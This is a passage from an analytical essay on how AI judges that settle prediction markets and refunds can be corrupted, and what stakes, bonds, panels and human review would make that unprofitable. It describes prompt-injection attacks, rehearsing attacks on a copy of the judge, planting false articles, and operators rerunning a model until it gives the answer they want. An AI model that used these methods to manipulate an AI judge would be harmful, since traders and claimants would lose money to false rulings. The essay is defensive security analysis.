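*SecPO* (2026) directly measured the cost of attacking Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. A successful attack took an average of 109 queries and cost $5.92. After the model was trained to resist, the averages rose to 227 queries and $34.90. The training also cut the success rate to roughly a tenth, and these figures exclude abandoned searches, so the full cost must have risen by more than sixfold.

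Contest prizes give another estimate of the cost. The AI security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a contest in 2025 with $171,800 in prizes, partly paid for by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zou, Lin and colleagues report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that contestants made 1.8 million attacks and more than 60,000 succeeded, or less than $3 in prizes per success. The later contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed paid $40,000 for 8,648 successes, or $4.63 each.

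Laboratories also pay bounties to people who report flaws privately so that the company can fix them. GReverse's *OpenAI Puts $25K Bounty on Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers $25,000 for critical flaws in its agents, but this is unconfirmed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, announced in November that several laboratories were jointly funding a large three-week bounty for prompt injections against agents already in use.

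These prices understate what a thief would have to pay. Sponsors set a contest's budget before anyone knows how many attacks will succeed, so the price per success depends partly on how many people take part, and most of them earn nothing. Gray Swan paid 161 people out of thousands, and the ten best also got fast-tracked job interviews, which may have been worth more to them than the money. A thief would also want extra pay for the risk of prison.

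An unclaimed prize also doesn't prove that a model is hard to fool. Nobody won the $5,000 top prize in the contest that Uchibeke studied, but at that level separate software blocked every payment, so fooling the model wasn't enough to win. And someone who could gain $495,000 by exploiting a flaw has little financial reason to report it for $25,000.

### Planting evidence

An attacker can plant a false story in a source the model reads, rather than give the model instructions. Hall thinks this would be expensive with major news outlets but possible with smaller ones, and recommends using many independent sources.

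*Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, treats a language model's estimate of an event's probability as a weighted average of what its sources imply. Corrupting one source can then change the estimate by at most that source's weight. With 20 equally weighted sources, one false report moves the estimate by no more than 5 percentage points. If all 20 correctly imply Yes, an attacker has to corrupt 11 of them to push the estimate below 50%.

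The post is about a continuously changing price, where a small error does little damage, but a small error in a final ruling can move all the money. If honest sources leave the estimate at 52%, for example, a single false report can reverse the outcome. The proof also assumes that the sources are independent and that the model takes a weighted average of them. A page containing a successful prompt injection could make the model ignore the other 19.

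A reply to the post objects that if the judge depends on a list of trusted sources, "you don't need an LLM" and could use the sources directly. The reply is right about security, since even a model that reads its sources perfectly is only as hard to corrupt as those sources are. But somebody still has to read the articles and apply the contract's wording to them.

Models may also use poor sources when they can choose their own. *When Hallucination Costs Millions* (2025) tested 17 models on questions about cryptocurrency and found that they preferred unreliable web searches to specialised tools for reading blockchain data. The best model answered 67.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% for people. Newer models are probably better, and a platform can avoid some of the problem by specifying the list of sources in advance, as Hall suggests.

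Practicing on a copy of the judge lowers the cost of this attack too. An attacker can show the copy invented articles to find out how many it takes to change the ruling, and which sources matter most, before paying to plant any.

### Corrupting whoever runs the model

A dishonest operator could use another model, change the prompt, leave out an inconvenient article or lie about the result. The cost of corruption is then whatever bribe the operator would accept, no matter how well the model resists attack.

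Even an honest operator may not know which model answered. When Anthropic's safety filters stopped a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. In the hardest coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself was compromised. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, June 2026) drew attention to another hidden change, in which Anthropic limited how well its models helped with building competing AI systems. Neither change involved settling bets, but both show that recording a hosted model's name on a blockchain doesn't keep its behavior from changing. A public file of weights does, provided that the operator actually uses it.

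An operator can also cheat without altering anything. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects to Hall's proposal because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. A graphics chip does thousands of calculations at once, and the order in which they finish can vary. Because the chip rounds its results, a different order can produce slightly different numbers. If two next words are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards.

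A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. This rarely matters when the question is clear, but when it is close, the operator can choose the answer. Suppose the model says Yes in 90% of runs and No in the rest. An operator who wants No can run it until No appears, which takes ten runs on average and costs 50 cents at 5 cents a run. That No is a genuine output of the right model, so a trader who repeats the run and gets Yes can't prove that anyone cheated.

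EigenAI addresses this with a system that runs a model's calculation identically every time. According to Bankless, it requires everyone to use the same type of chip and replaces the standard mathematical software with versions that keep the calculations in a fixed order. EigenAI's developers report identical results in all 10,000 test runs. An operator publishes an encrypted result, which anyone can challenge within a set period. If someone does, independent verifiers repeat the run inside secure hardware. If their result differs, the operator loses a deposit, and part of it goes to the challenger.

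This can catch an operator who swaps the model, alters the prompt or misreports the answer. The system also has to fix any random choices in advance to prevent repeated runs. The deposit has to be large compared with what a cheat could gain from the market.

Verifiers also need the same evidence as the operator. A web page may have changed by the time they repeat the run, so the operator has to save a copy, and somebody has to check that the copy is genuine. The forum post on planted evidence suggests certificates that prove a page came from a particular website. Such certificates would catch an operator who invented an article, but not the altered map of Myrnohrad, which really was on the institute's site.

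Rerunning the model doesn't correct for a prompt injection. If the injection produces a false ruling once, every verifier who runs the same model on the same text will get the same ruling, and the system will confirm it.

Exact reproducibility even helps this attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed. But with a reproducible judge, an attack that works in a test run is certain to work at settlement if the rest of the input is the same. A platform could reduce that certainty by seeding the model's random choices with a random number drawn after the evidence is final. Verifiers could still repeat the run, but the attacker would need text that works for most of the possible numbers.

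## How much value can a judge safely control?

A judge can safely control a sum of money if nobody can expect to profit from corrupting it. For a single ruling, that means

s × π ≤ F + d × S

On the left, π is the manipulation gain and s is the chance that the attack produces the false ruling. On the right, F is the money the attacker spends whether or not the attack works, S is the stake the attacker could lose as a punishment, and d is the chance of losing it. The right-hand side is the total cost of corruption, C.

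The earlier attacker bought 500,000 No shares for $5,000. The shares cost the same whether or not the attack succeeds, so it is simplest to count their cost in F and let π be the full payout of $500,000. Suppose the attacker also spends $15,000 on fake evidence, has a 20% chance of success, and has a 50% chance of losing a $100,000 stake. The attack brings in $100,000 on average and costs $20,000 + $50,000 = $70,000, for an expected profit of $30,000. That profit would fall to zero if the stake rose to $160,000, the chance of losing it rose to 80%, or the chance of success fell to 14%.

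Dividing the right-hand side by s gives the largest gain the judge can withstand, here $70,000 / 0.2 = $350,000.

The chances s and d don't have to add up to one. A corrupt voter can win the ruling and lose the stake later, while someone whose prompt injection fails may lose nothing and try again.

The inequality compares averages, so it describes an attacker who will take any bet with a positive expected profit. Most people would want better odds before risking $100,000, which gives the judge some extra protection. But someone who wants a false ruling for political reasons may not need a profit.

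### Whose money is at risk?

A language model has no money to lose, so S is zero unless someone else supplies it. If the attacker has practised on an exact copy of the judge, s can also be close to one. The inequality then reduces to π ≤ F, and a judge that costs $5,000 to fool can safely control about $5,000. The law can punish an attacker even when nobody has posted a stake, but this adds little protection if the attacker is anonymous.

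An operator or insurer can post a stake for the model, but whether it deters an attack depends on who would lose it. Suppose an operator posts $1 million and has a 50% chance of losing it after a false ruling. Anyone bribing the operator must then offer at least $500,000. Someone who fools the model with hidden text loses none of that money, so the stake doesn't deter them. The stake still gives the operator a reason to protect the model and provides a fund to repay victims. An insurer's money works in much the same way, since the insurer can refuse to cover a judge that is easy to fool.

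A platform can put an outside attacker's own money at risk only by requiring a bond from people who submit evidence. This is possible in a prediction market but hardly possible in a shop that handles refunds.

Even an operator may have little to lose. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payment systems for AI agents, analyses arrangements that hold a client's money until an evaluator approves the agent's work. One design, ERC-8183, lets an interested party choose a single evaluator that has posted no bond. If that evaluator expects to earn $500 from future jobs, a $500 bribe covers everything it could lose, whether the client deposited $1,000 or $1 million. A newly created evaluator has no future earnings to lose. A client who acts as the evaluator can refuse to pay for good work without bribing anyone.

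The survey also works out how large a bond would have to be. If t evaluators must approve a payment, a false approval gains g, and cheats then have a chance q of losing their bonds, each bond must be larger than

g / (t × q)

If the gain is $90,000, three approvals are needed and the chance of punishment is 50%, the required bond is $60,000 per approver. This bond grows in proportion to the gain, while the $500 of future earnings stays the same.

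### Paying enforcers enough to stay honest

A well-paid job can also serve as a stake. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered how to pay police officers and other enforcers who might take bribes. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out their model in a few lines. An enforcer earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. One who takes a bribe b has a chance p of getting caught, which means losing the job and earning v. Otherwise the enforcer keeps both the wage and the bribe. Honesty pays at least as well as corruption if

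w − v ≥ b × (1 − p) / p

To deter a $10,000 bribe when the chance of detection is 20%, the job must pay $40,000 more than the alternative. If the chance of detection is 5%, the premium rises to $190,000. This is the same inequality as before, with no outlay, a chance of success of 1 − p, and the wage premium as the stake.

Such a premium is expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggested selling the job for the value of the premium. The enforcer pays $40,000 at the start and earns it back through the higher wage. In theory, an employer could then save on inspections by charging a very high entry fee and catching cheats very rarely. But Olken points out that the employer would have a reason to fire honest workers and resell their jobs. A platform that keeps the stakes it slashes has the same incentive, which is one reason to give the money to the victims instead.

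Field studies that Olken reviews support parts of the model, but they also show how hard it is to make punishment likely. In an Indonesian experiment, some villages building roads learned that their projects were certain to be audited, rather than facing the usual 4% chance. The share of spending that went missing fell from about 28% to 19%. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which didn't prove theft. Officials' relatives also became more likely to get paid work on audited projects, which the auditors didn't check. A platform therefore can't assume that d is 100% just because it reviews every ruling.

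The evidence on pay comes from a 1996 crackdown on corruption in Buenos Aires hospitals. The prices hospitals paid for supplies fell by about 15% while inspections were most intense, and were still about 10% below their old level after inspections eased. Higher pay for purchasing officers made a detectable difference only in the later period. This fits the model, since good pay deters corruption only if there is some risk of losing it, and pay may add little when inspections are very intense.

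### How much stake one market needs

Becker and Stigler's enforcer decides alone. When people vote on an outcome, an attacker needs only some of the votes, so the total stake has to be larger than the gain. Liu and colleagues require the voters in a market to commit at least

r = π / α

where α is the corruption threshold. If a false ruling would gain $1 million and half the votes decide the outcome, the market needs $2 million of stake, because an attacker with half the votes then has $1 million to lose. With UMA's 65% threshold, it needs about $1.54 million. A higher threshold reduces the stake required, but it also lets a smaller minority block an answer.

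The rule assumes that cheating voters lose all the stake they used. If punishment is uncertain, the requirement becomes π / (α × d), where d is the chance of punishment, so a one-in-four chance raises the $2 million to $8 million. A small penalty also raises the requirement. If cheats lost only 0.1% of their stake, which is UMA's penalty for a wrong vote, a $1 million gain would require about $1.5 billion of stake at UMA's threshold, over thirty times the value of all UMA tokens in May 2026. UMA penalises only the losing side, so a successful attacker would lose nothing.

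Liu and colleagues therefore add a trusted authority that can punish the winning side. The vote settles the market and winners collect their money at once, but the stake behind the winning answer stays locked for a while (48 hours in their simulation). During that time, anyone who thinks the result is wrong can post a bond and appeal to the authority. The authority can't reverse the payout, but it can slash the voters who backed a false answer and use the money to compensate traders. If a market needs more stake than all the voters have, it goes directly to the authority.

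### When the same stake covers several markets

Voters often face several disputes at once. Using one stake for all of them, known as restaking, means voters don't have to divide their money in advance, but they can lose each dollar only once.

Suppose three voters have $1 million each, and each voter commits the full amount to the same three markets. A false ruling in any one market would yield $0.9 million, and half the votes decide the outcome. Each market appears to have $3 million behind it, so corrupting one puts $1.5 million at risk, which is all of one voter's stake and half of another's.

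To corrupt a second market, the first voter reuses the same $1 million. The second voter uses another $500,000 and now has the full $1 million at risk. A third market adds nothing to the risk, because neither voter has anything more to lose. The table shows the smallest stake an attacker must risk in this case and in one where the same $3 million is split among thirty voters with $100,000 each.

| Markets corrupted | Total gain | Stake at risk, three voters | Stake at risk, thirty voters |
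|---|---|---|---|
| One | $0.9 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Two | $1.8 million | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Three | $2.7 million | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |

With three voters, corrupting one market loses $600,000, but corrupting all three gains $700,000. A platform that checked each market separately would miss this.

Liu and colleagues propose a test with two parts. First, each market's own total committed stake, W, must be at least r. In the example, r is $0.9 million / 0.5 = $1.8 million and W is $3 million, so all three markets pass this part.

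Second, the platform divides each market's requirement among its voters in proportion to the stake they committed to it. A voter's shares, added up over all the markets, must not exceed what that voter owns:

r₁ × w₁/W₁ + r₂ × w₂/W₂ + … ≤ σ

Here w₁ is the amount the voter committed to the first market, and σ is the voter's whole stake. In the example, each voter bears a third of each market's $1.8 million, or $600,000. One market fits within the voter's $1 million stake. Three would take $1.8 million, so they fail the test.

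Two markets, which come to $1.2 million per voter, also fail the test, even though attacking both would lose the attacker $200,000. Passing the test is therefore sufficient for security but not necessary.

That caution makes more sense when each voter holds a smaller stake. If thirty people split the stake, fifteen of them control exactly half the votes in both markets. They risk $1.5 million to gain $1.8 million, so the attack is profitable. With three voters, the attack fails only because half the votes is one and a half voters' share, so two voters must take part and the second must risk their whole stake.

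### Why the test works

The proof divides the gain from an attack among the attackers and shows that no attacker's part is larger than their loss. For each market they corrupt, it charges the attackers r/W for every dollar of stake they used there, which is 60 cents in the example. Winning the vote takes at least α × W dollars of stake, so the charges for that market add up to at least α × r, which equals π. The total gain therefore can't be larger than the total charge.

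The first part of the test keeps r/W at or below 1, so each attacking voter's charge is no more than the number of dollars used. The second part keeps the charge at or below everything the voter owns. A punished voter loses the smaller of these two amounts, so the loss always covers the charge. Summing over the attacking voters shows that together they can't gain more than they lose.

Liu and colleagues also prove that reusing stake doesn't let the same money protect more markets under this test. Voters can find commitments that pass the test only if the markets' requirements add up to no more than the voters' combined stake. In the example, the voters have $3 million, but two markets require $3.6 million and three require $5.4 million. The voters could still settle the markets one at a time, waiting for the stake to unlock after each, if traders accepted a few days' delay.

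This makes the record of UMA's past disputes less reassuring. Liu and colleagues found enough stake for nearly all of them, but they counted each market separately, even though the same stake decides every dispute in a voting round. The stake may have been enough for some of those markets individually but not together.

### Paying for security again and again

Honest voters get their stake back, so requiring $2 million in stakes to protect $1 million costs them only what the money could have earned elsewhere. At 10% a year, locking up $2 million for a week costs about $3,800. Over a year, $200,000 would protect 52 rulings, one after another, each worth $1 million to an attacker.

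Security costs far more when an attacker has no stake to lose. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) studies this problem in Bitcoin, where people called miners run computers that compete to add a block of payments to the ledger about every ten minutes. The miner who adds the block collects a reward. Anyone who controls most of the computing power can rewrite recent payments and spend the same money twice.

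The argument takes three equations. Competition drives the miners' spending up until it equals the reward, p, so if N is the amount of computing power and c is the cost of running one unit for ten minutes,

N × c = p

An attacker needs A times as much computing power as the honest miners, for as long as it takes to add t blocks. The attack doesn't pay if this costs more than its value, V:

A × t × N × c > V

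Putting the two together gives

p > V / (A × t)

In Budish's main example, A × t is about 20, so the reward for every block must be at least 5% of what one attack could gain. Protecting Bitcoin against a $1 billion attack would then cost about $2.6 trillion a year. The honest system has to pay for enough security all the time, while the attacker pays for only a couple of hours of computing. Budish compares this to a bank that has to employ enough guards to defeat any robber because there are no police or courts.

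The attack may cost the attacker even less, because they collect the rewards for the blocks they add. If the attacker is as efficient as other miners and the attack doesn't reduce Bitcoin's price, these rewards pay for the whole attack.

In a simplified version with a single round, the payment to honest participants must at least equal the gain from an attack. Protecting 52 rulings worth $1 million each would then cost $52 million a year, compared with $200,000 with stakes. Budish estimates an even larger difference for Bitcoin, which is about 2,500 times cheaper to secure if attackers lose the value of their equipment.

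Law can make security cheaper still, because the same police and courts protect many people and work mostly by threatening punishment. A company that appoints a known operator to run an AI judge can sue that operator, so it may need only a modest deposit from them. An anonymous operator has to deposit enough money to replace the threat of legal punishment.

### Gains the platform can't see

All these calculations depend on π, and a platform may not know what a false ruling is worth. *Augur* (2015), the white paper for the Augur prediction market, distinguishes the open interest on Augur itself from "parasitic" open interest, meaning bets elsewhere that are settled by its rulings. Augur can measure only its own open interest, so nobody can be certain that its oracle is secure.

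If a market holds $1 million and other platforms hold another $4 million in bets on the same ruling, the stake required at a 50% threshold rises from $2 million to $10 million. A platform that knows only about its own market would ask for $2 million, so an attacker could risk $1 million to gain up to $5 million.

A company that runs its own judge has the same problem. According to *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019), any oracle that relies on incentives, even a centralised one, must make lying cost more than everything people could gain from it, including gains from outside the system. If an AI judge handles refunds, for example, a ruling that a heater was faulty might be worth $80 to the customer as a refund but far more as evidence in a lawsuit.

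The obvious estimate of π is sometimes too high. *STAKESURE* (2024), a study of the stakes that protect blockchains, considers an attacker who replaces recent transactions with a different version. The simplest bound on the profit is all the money on the blockchain, but only recent transactions tied to something outside the blockchain, such as the delivery of goods, are vulnerable. Older transactions are safe because, once enough time has passed, users can agree on which version came first and ignore the later one.

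A refund system allows a similar estimate. If it pays out $20,000 a day and staff would notice an attack within three days, an attacker can take at most $60,000, even if the shop spends $7.3 million a year on refunds. Noticing attacks sooner or capping payments would reduce the stake required. But the estimate holds only if staff do notice within three days.

### When the stake loses its value

A stake held in an oracle's own token loses value when the token's price falls, so a stake that was large enough for a market when voters committed it may be too small by the time they vote.

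If an attack lowers the token's price, the attackers lose money on their own tokens unless they have arranged to profit from the fall. They can do this by short selling, which means borrowing tokens, selling them and buying them back later at a lower price. Suppose an attacker has staked $1 million of tokens and sold another $1 million short. If the price falls by 80%, the short sale earns $800,000, which offsets the fall in the stake's value. When the platform slashes the stake, now worth $200,000, the attacker's total loss is $200,000, a fifth of the intended punishment.

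Budish raises this possibility for large cryptocurrencies, where the market for such bets is big enough. In April 2024, open contracts on Bitcoin's future price were worth about $24 billion on crypto exchanges alone. Short selling millions of dollars of a small token like UMA's would be much harder, because someone has to lend the tokens or take the other side of the bet. A deposit in dollars avoids the problem, since its value doesn't depend on the oracle's reputation.

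When a fall in the token's price is the only punishment for a successful attack, as on UMA, small holders may ignore it. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) shows how much this can save a briber. Suppose a holder has $10,000 of tokens and expects a successful attack to halve the price, but sees only a 1% chance that their own participation will decide the outcome. Taking the bribe then adds only $50 to the holder's expected loss, even though a successful attack would cost them $5,000. A briber could win over 100 such holders for slightly more than $5,000 in total, instead of $500,000.

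Slashing removes this discount. Each cheat loses their own stake whether or not their vote was decisive, so the bribe has to cover it.

### If nobody can establish the truth

Punishment works only if somebody later finds out that the ruling was false. The security proof assumes that someone appeals every manipulated result, that the reviewer then slashes the right people, and that each question has a correct answer voters can find from public evidence. When traders disagree about whether Zelensky's outfit was a suit, the reviewer can't identify a false vote, so d is close to zero and even a very large stake gives little protection. Liu and colleagues exclude such markets from their guarantee.

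In ordinary refunds, the question usually has a clear answer, but finding it may cost more than the refund. A platform could keep d above zero by investigating a random sample of claims. If it checked one claim in fifty and caught every false claim it checked, deterring a $100 fraud with no other cost would take a penalty of about $4,900, by Becker and Stigler's formula.

Someone might also corrupt the reviewer. If cheating voters stand to lose a $1 million stake but can bribe the reviewer for $300,000, the stake deters them only as much as a $300,000 loss would. One reviewer may protect many markets, so the bribe has to be compared with the total gain from cheating in all of them. Requiring the reviewer to post a stake would not solve the problem, because someone else would have to review the decision to take it.

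Ethereum, which uses stakes instead of Bitcoin's computing contest, can identify participants who approve two conflicting versions of the ledger and slash their stakes. But Budish describes a proof that attackers with at least two-thirds of the stake can withdraw their money before the punishment takes effect, because they control the system that would impose it. Stopping them requires something outside the system, such as a court.

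### What contracts can promise when judges take bribes

So far we have considered how to protect a fixed amount of money, but people can also respond to an unreliable judge by letting it control less. *Contracting in the Presence of Judicial Agency* (Bond, 2009) models two parties who write a contract knowing that the judge who enforces it may take bribes.

Suppose a contract requires a builder to use good materials and to pay a penalty, Z, for using bad ones. The judge can see which materials the builder used. Both sides can bribe the judge, who keeps all the money and favours whoever offers more, with a head start for the side that is in the right. Bribery also carries risks, such as prison and damage to the judge's career. Suppose these risks are equivalent to a cost of $100,000 when the bribe is for a false ruling and $20,000 when it is for a correct one.

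If the penalty Z is $90,000, a false ruling isn't worth buying, and an honest builder ends up $90,000 better off than a dishonest one. If Z is $500,000, both sides bribe the judge. Bribes and the risks of paying them then use up most of the advantage of being in the right, and an honest builder ends up only $80,000 better off, which is the difference between the two costs. Raising the penalty from $90,000 to $500,000 therefore makes the contract slightly worse at keeping the builder honest.

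In this example, no penalty can give the builder an incentive of more than $100,000 to be honest. If cheap materials would save the builder $150,000, no contract that this judge enforces can prevent cheating. Bond generalizes this to judges who differ in how much they cost to bribe, proving that the incentive a contract provides can never exceed the average cost of buying a false ruling, however large the stated penalty.

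The same mathematics applies if the parties spend the money legally on lawyers, as long as spending more helps them win regardless of the merits. With an AI judge, they might spend it testing thousands of versions of a submission against a copy of the model. An honest claimant might then have to pay for the same service to keep up. And if anyone can buy a false ruling from the model for $5,000, a contract it enforces gives people an incentive of at most about $5,000 to keep their promises.

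In the model, very corruptible judges may also have clean records. When people expect corruption, they don't write the contracts that would tempt a judge, so few bribes occur. The harm is that people forgo useful agreements. An AI judge's record of settling thousands of $50 claims without a known attack is therefore little evidence of how it would handle a $500,000 claim.

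## Do panels of models, or an AI ruling followed by a vote, make corruption harder?

A platform can avoid relying on a single model by taking the majority answer from several, or by letting people vote to overturn the model's ruling. Panels add less protection than they would if each model erred independently, because models tend to make the same mistakes and often read the same evidence. A vote can correct a model's mistake, but some voting rules let a small group of voters uphold a false ruling.

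### How often AI judges are right

Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o settled 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in trading. It was right 89.3% of the time overall, 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. It had trouble counting events or putting them in order, such as when deciding whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. UMA's own agent was less accurate overall, at about 78%, but reached about 95% when early and ambiguous cases were excluded, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025).

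*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a Yale thesis by Tarun Kota, tested three models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that the thesis calls GPT-5 Nano in some places and GPT-4o in others. All three read the same search results, up to ten per question. Each model alone answered 81.2% to 82.4% of the questions correctly. Answering No to every question would have been correct 59% of the time.

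Stronger models have done better. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro to resolve forecasting questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. An expert checked 100 of the 1,499 rulings and found four mistakes, and the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). But they had kept only questions that other agents rated as clear and almost certain to be resolvable, and traders often write worse ones.

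Two of the four mistakes were on questions that the system should have cancelled because the required data didn't exist. The Gemini agents never cancelled a question on their own. They tended to accept the short extracts in Google's search results without checking whether the contract allowed that source, which an attacker could exploit.

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave five models a harder test, 259 disputed Polymarket markets, and compared their answers with UMA's. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA 89.58% of the time, Qwen Max 89.19%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 88.03%, GPT-4o 78.38% and a search version of GPT-4o 71.43%.

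Agreement with UMA isn't the same as accuracy, since a model that correctly answered No in the minerals market would count as wrong here. Some of the agreement probably also comes from easy cases, because many disputes are only about a proposal made too early.

The people who propose outcomes on Polymarket seem to be more accurate than any of these models. According to *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026), the first proposal matched the final settlement between 99.8% and 99.9% of the time from September to November 2025. That figure is inflated because a proposal that nobody disputes automatically becomes the settlement. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives 98.2% for human answers to UMA's oracle. People also choose which markets to answer and when, while the models had to answer every question in most of these tests. These models are all older than the best ones available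 in late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes.

### Why three models count for little more than one

The case for a panel rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each voter is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. For three models that are each right 82% of the time, the chance that at least two are right is

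0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 91%

Kota's panel didn't come close to this. The best single model was right 82.42% of the time, and a simple majority vote was right 82.93%. Giving more weight to confident models raised that to 83.43%. This is 1.01 percentage points better than the best single model, or 12 questions out of 1,189. Kota calls the gain significant but doesn't report a statistical test for it.

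The panel gained so little because the models failed on many of the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. It ranged from 0.529 to 0.689 across Kota's three pairs of models. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula to convert such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k models have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

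k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Kota's correlations average about 0.60, so the three models are equivalent to 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

In Kohli's own panel, nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another. Together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. People disagree about many of the questions, so mistakes may be less common on plain matters of fact.

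A panel can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it. Choosing only accurate models doesn't solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

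Some of Kota's shared errors came from the evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten search results mentioned it, so all three models answered No.

Other errors came from the models' reasoning. Another question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The search results indicated cuts of about $825 billion. The correct answer was Yes, but all three models answered No, despite identifying these cuts, because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

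### Can an attacker fool the whole panel?

If all the models read the same search results, one planted article reaches every member of the panel. Kota didn't test this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, built a benchmark for such attacks, which mixes false documents into the evidence in varying proportions. Some are genuine news articles with a date, name or number changed, so they keep the style of a reliable source. They found that fact-checking methods became less reliable when false documents were mixed in, which tests on clean evidence can't reveal. Giving each model its own search would help only if the searches found different sources.

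A panel can offer more protection against prompt injection than a single model, depending on how often an attack that fools one model also fools the others. Suppose 1% of the texts an attacker tries fool any given model. If success on one model is unrelated to success on another, only about 0.03% of texts fool at least two models on a panel of three. The attacker then needs about 3,400 attempts on average to win a majority, compared with 100 to fool a single model.

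If a text that fools one model also fools each of the others half the time, between 0.5% and 1.5% of texts fool at least two models, depending on how often they fool all three. The attacker then needs between 67 and 200 attempts, so the panel might be no harder to fool than one model, although each attempt costs more because it has to run on all three models. In the public contest described earlier, attacks that had beaten the strongest model worked on the others about half the time or more.

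### Does it help if the models debate?

In a second experiment, Kota let the models read each other's answers and reasoning and then revise their own. The final majority was right only 76.11% of the time, less often than any of the models working alone. Kota attributes this to confidently wrong models persuading models that were right.

The figures don't support that explanation. Models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. Most of the drop was there before the debate began. DeepSeek's first answers in this experiment, given before it saw what the other models thought, were right about 76% of the time, compared with 82% when it worked alone. Something else must have differed between the two experiments, perhaps the prompts.

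So the experiment gives no reason to expect debate to make models more accurate, though it doesn't show that debate makes them less accurate. Debate could also help an attacker, because a model convinced by a fabricated article may pass on a persuasive version of the argument to the others.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Disagreement between models is more useful as a warning that the majority may be wrong than as a way to find the right answer. Kota's models all agreed on 978 questions and were right on 88.3% of them. They split on the other 211, and the majority was right on only 57.8% of those.

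Each model also rated its confidence from 0 to 1. All three agreed, with an average confidence above about 0.91, on 563 questions (47% of the total). They got 12 of these wrong, an accuracy of 97.87%. Kota suggests settling such questions automatically and sending the rest to people.

This would nearly halve the review work. The expert who checked rulings for Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with some help from AI. At that speed, reviewing all 1,189 of Kota's questions would take about 258 hours, while reviewing only the remaining 626 would take about 136 hours.

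The 97.87% accuracy may not carry over to new questions. Kota used the same questions to set the confidence cutoff and to measure accuracy. Many of the questions were also closely related, since the 1,189 questions came from only 703 markets. For example, a market about which company will go public becomes a separate question for each company.

Designers could also let models abstain when there isn't enough evidence. Kota's models had to answer Yes or No, even when the search results contained only old forecasts. If they had been able to abstain, a person might have decided some of the questions they confidently got wrong. UMA's agent has a "Too Early" option, which makes it wait and try again.

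Picking out the doubtful cases before trading starts is much harder. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) found disputes in only 0.31% of 529,408 markets. Disputes were least common where a source directly reports a number and most common where somebody has to interpret media coverage. The rate was 1.64% for markets on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a particular word. A statistical model could rank markets by risk fairly well, but most of the markets it flagged were never disputed. When Wen and colleagues asked language models to predict disputes from a market's rules, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

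Requiring unanimity makes some attacks harder, because an attacker has to fool every model to get a false answer settled automatically. Fooling one or two only sends the case to people, and security then depends on how hard those people are to corrupt. Someone who controls a large share of UMA's votes, for example, could plant a contradictory article to make one model dissent, and then win the vote.

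### Why average accuracy says little about security

An attacker can choose the kinds of questions a panel gets wrong most often. Kota's panel was right about 83% of questions overall, 92.9% of sports questions, and only 58.0% of questions about companies, although there were only 50 of those. A platform that advertised the overall figure would overstate the panel's accuracy on company questions and understate it on sports.

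If the model and prompt are public, a trader can also use a copy to find questions that the judge will get wrong without any interference, and bet on the wrong answer while it is cheap. Other traders can do the same, which would raise the price and reduce the profit, but people who had bet on the true outcome would still lose money.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how easily someone could change a correct ruling. A useful security test would measure how many correct rulings change as someone adds false documents one at a time, and how much each document costs to plant.

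### An AI ruling that voters can overturn

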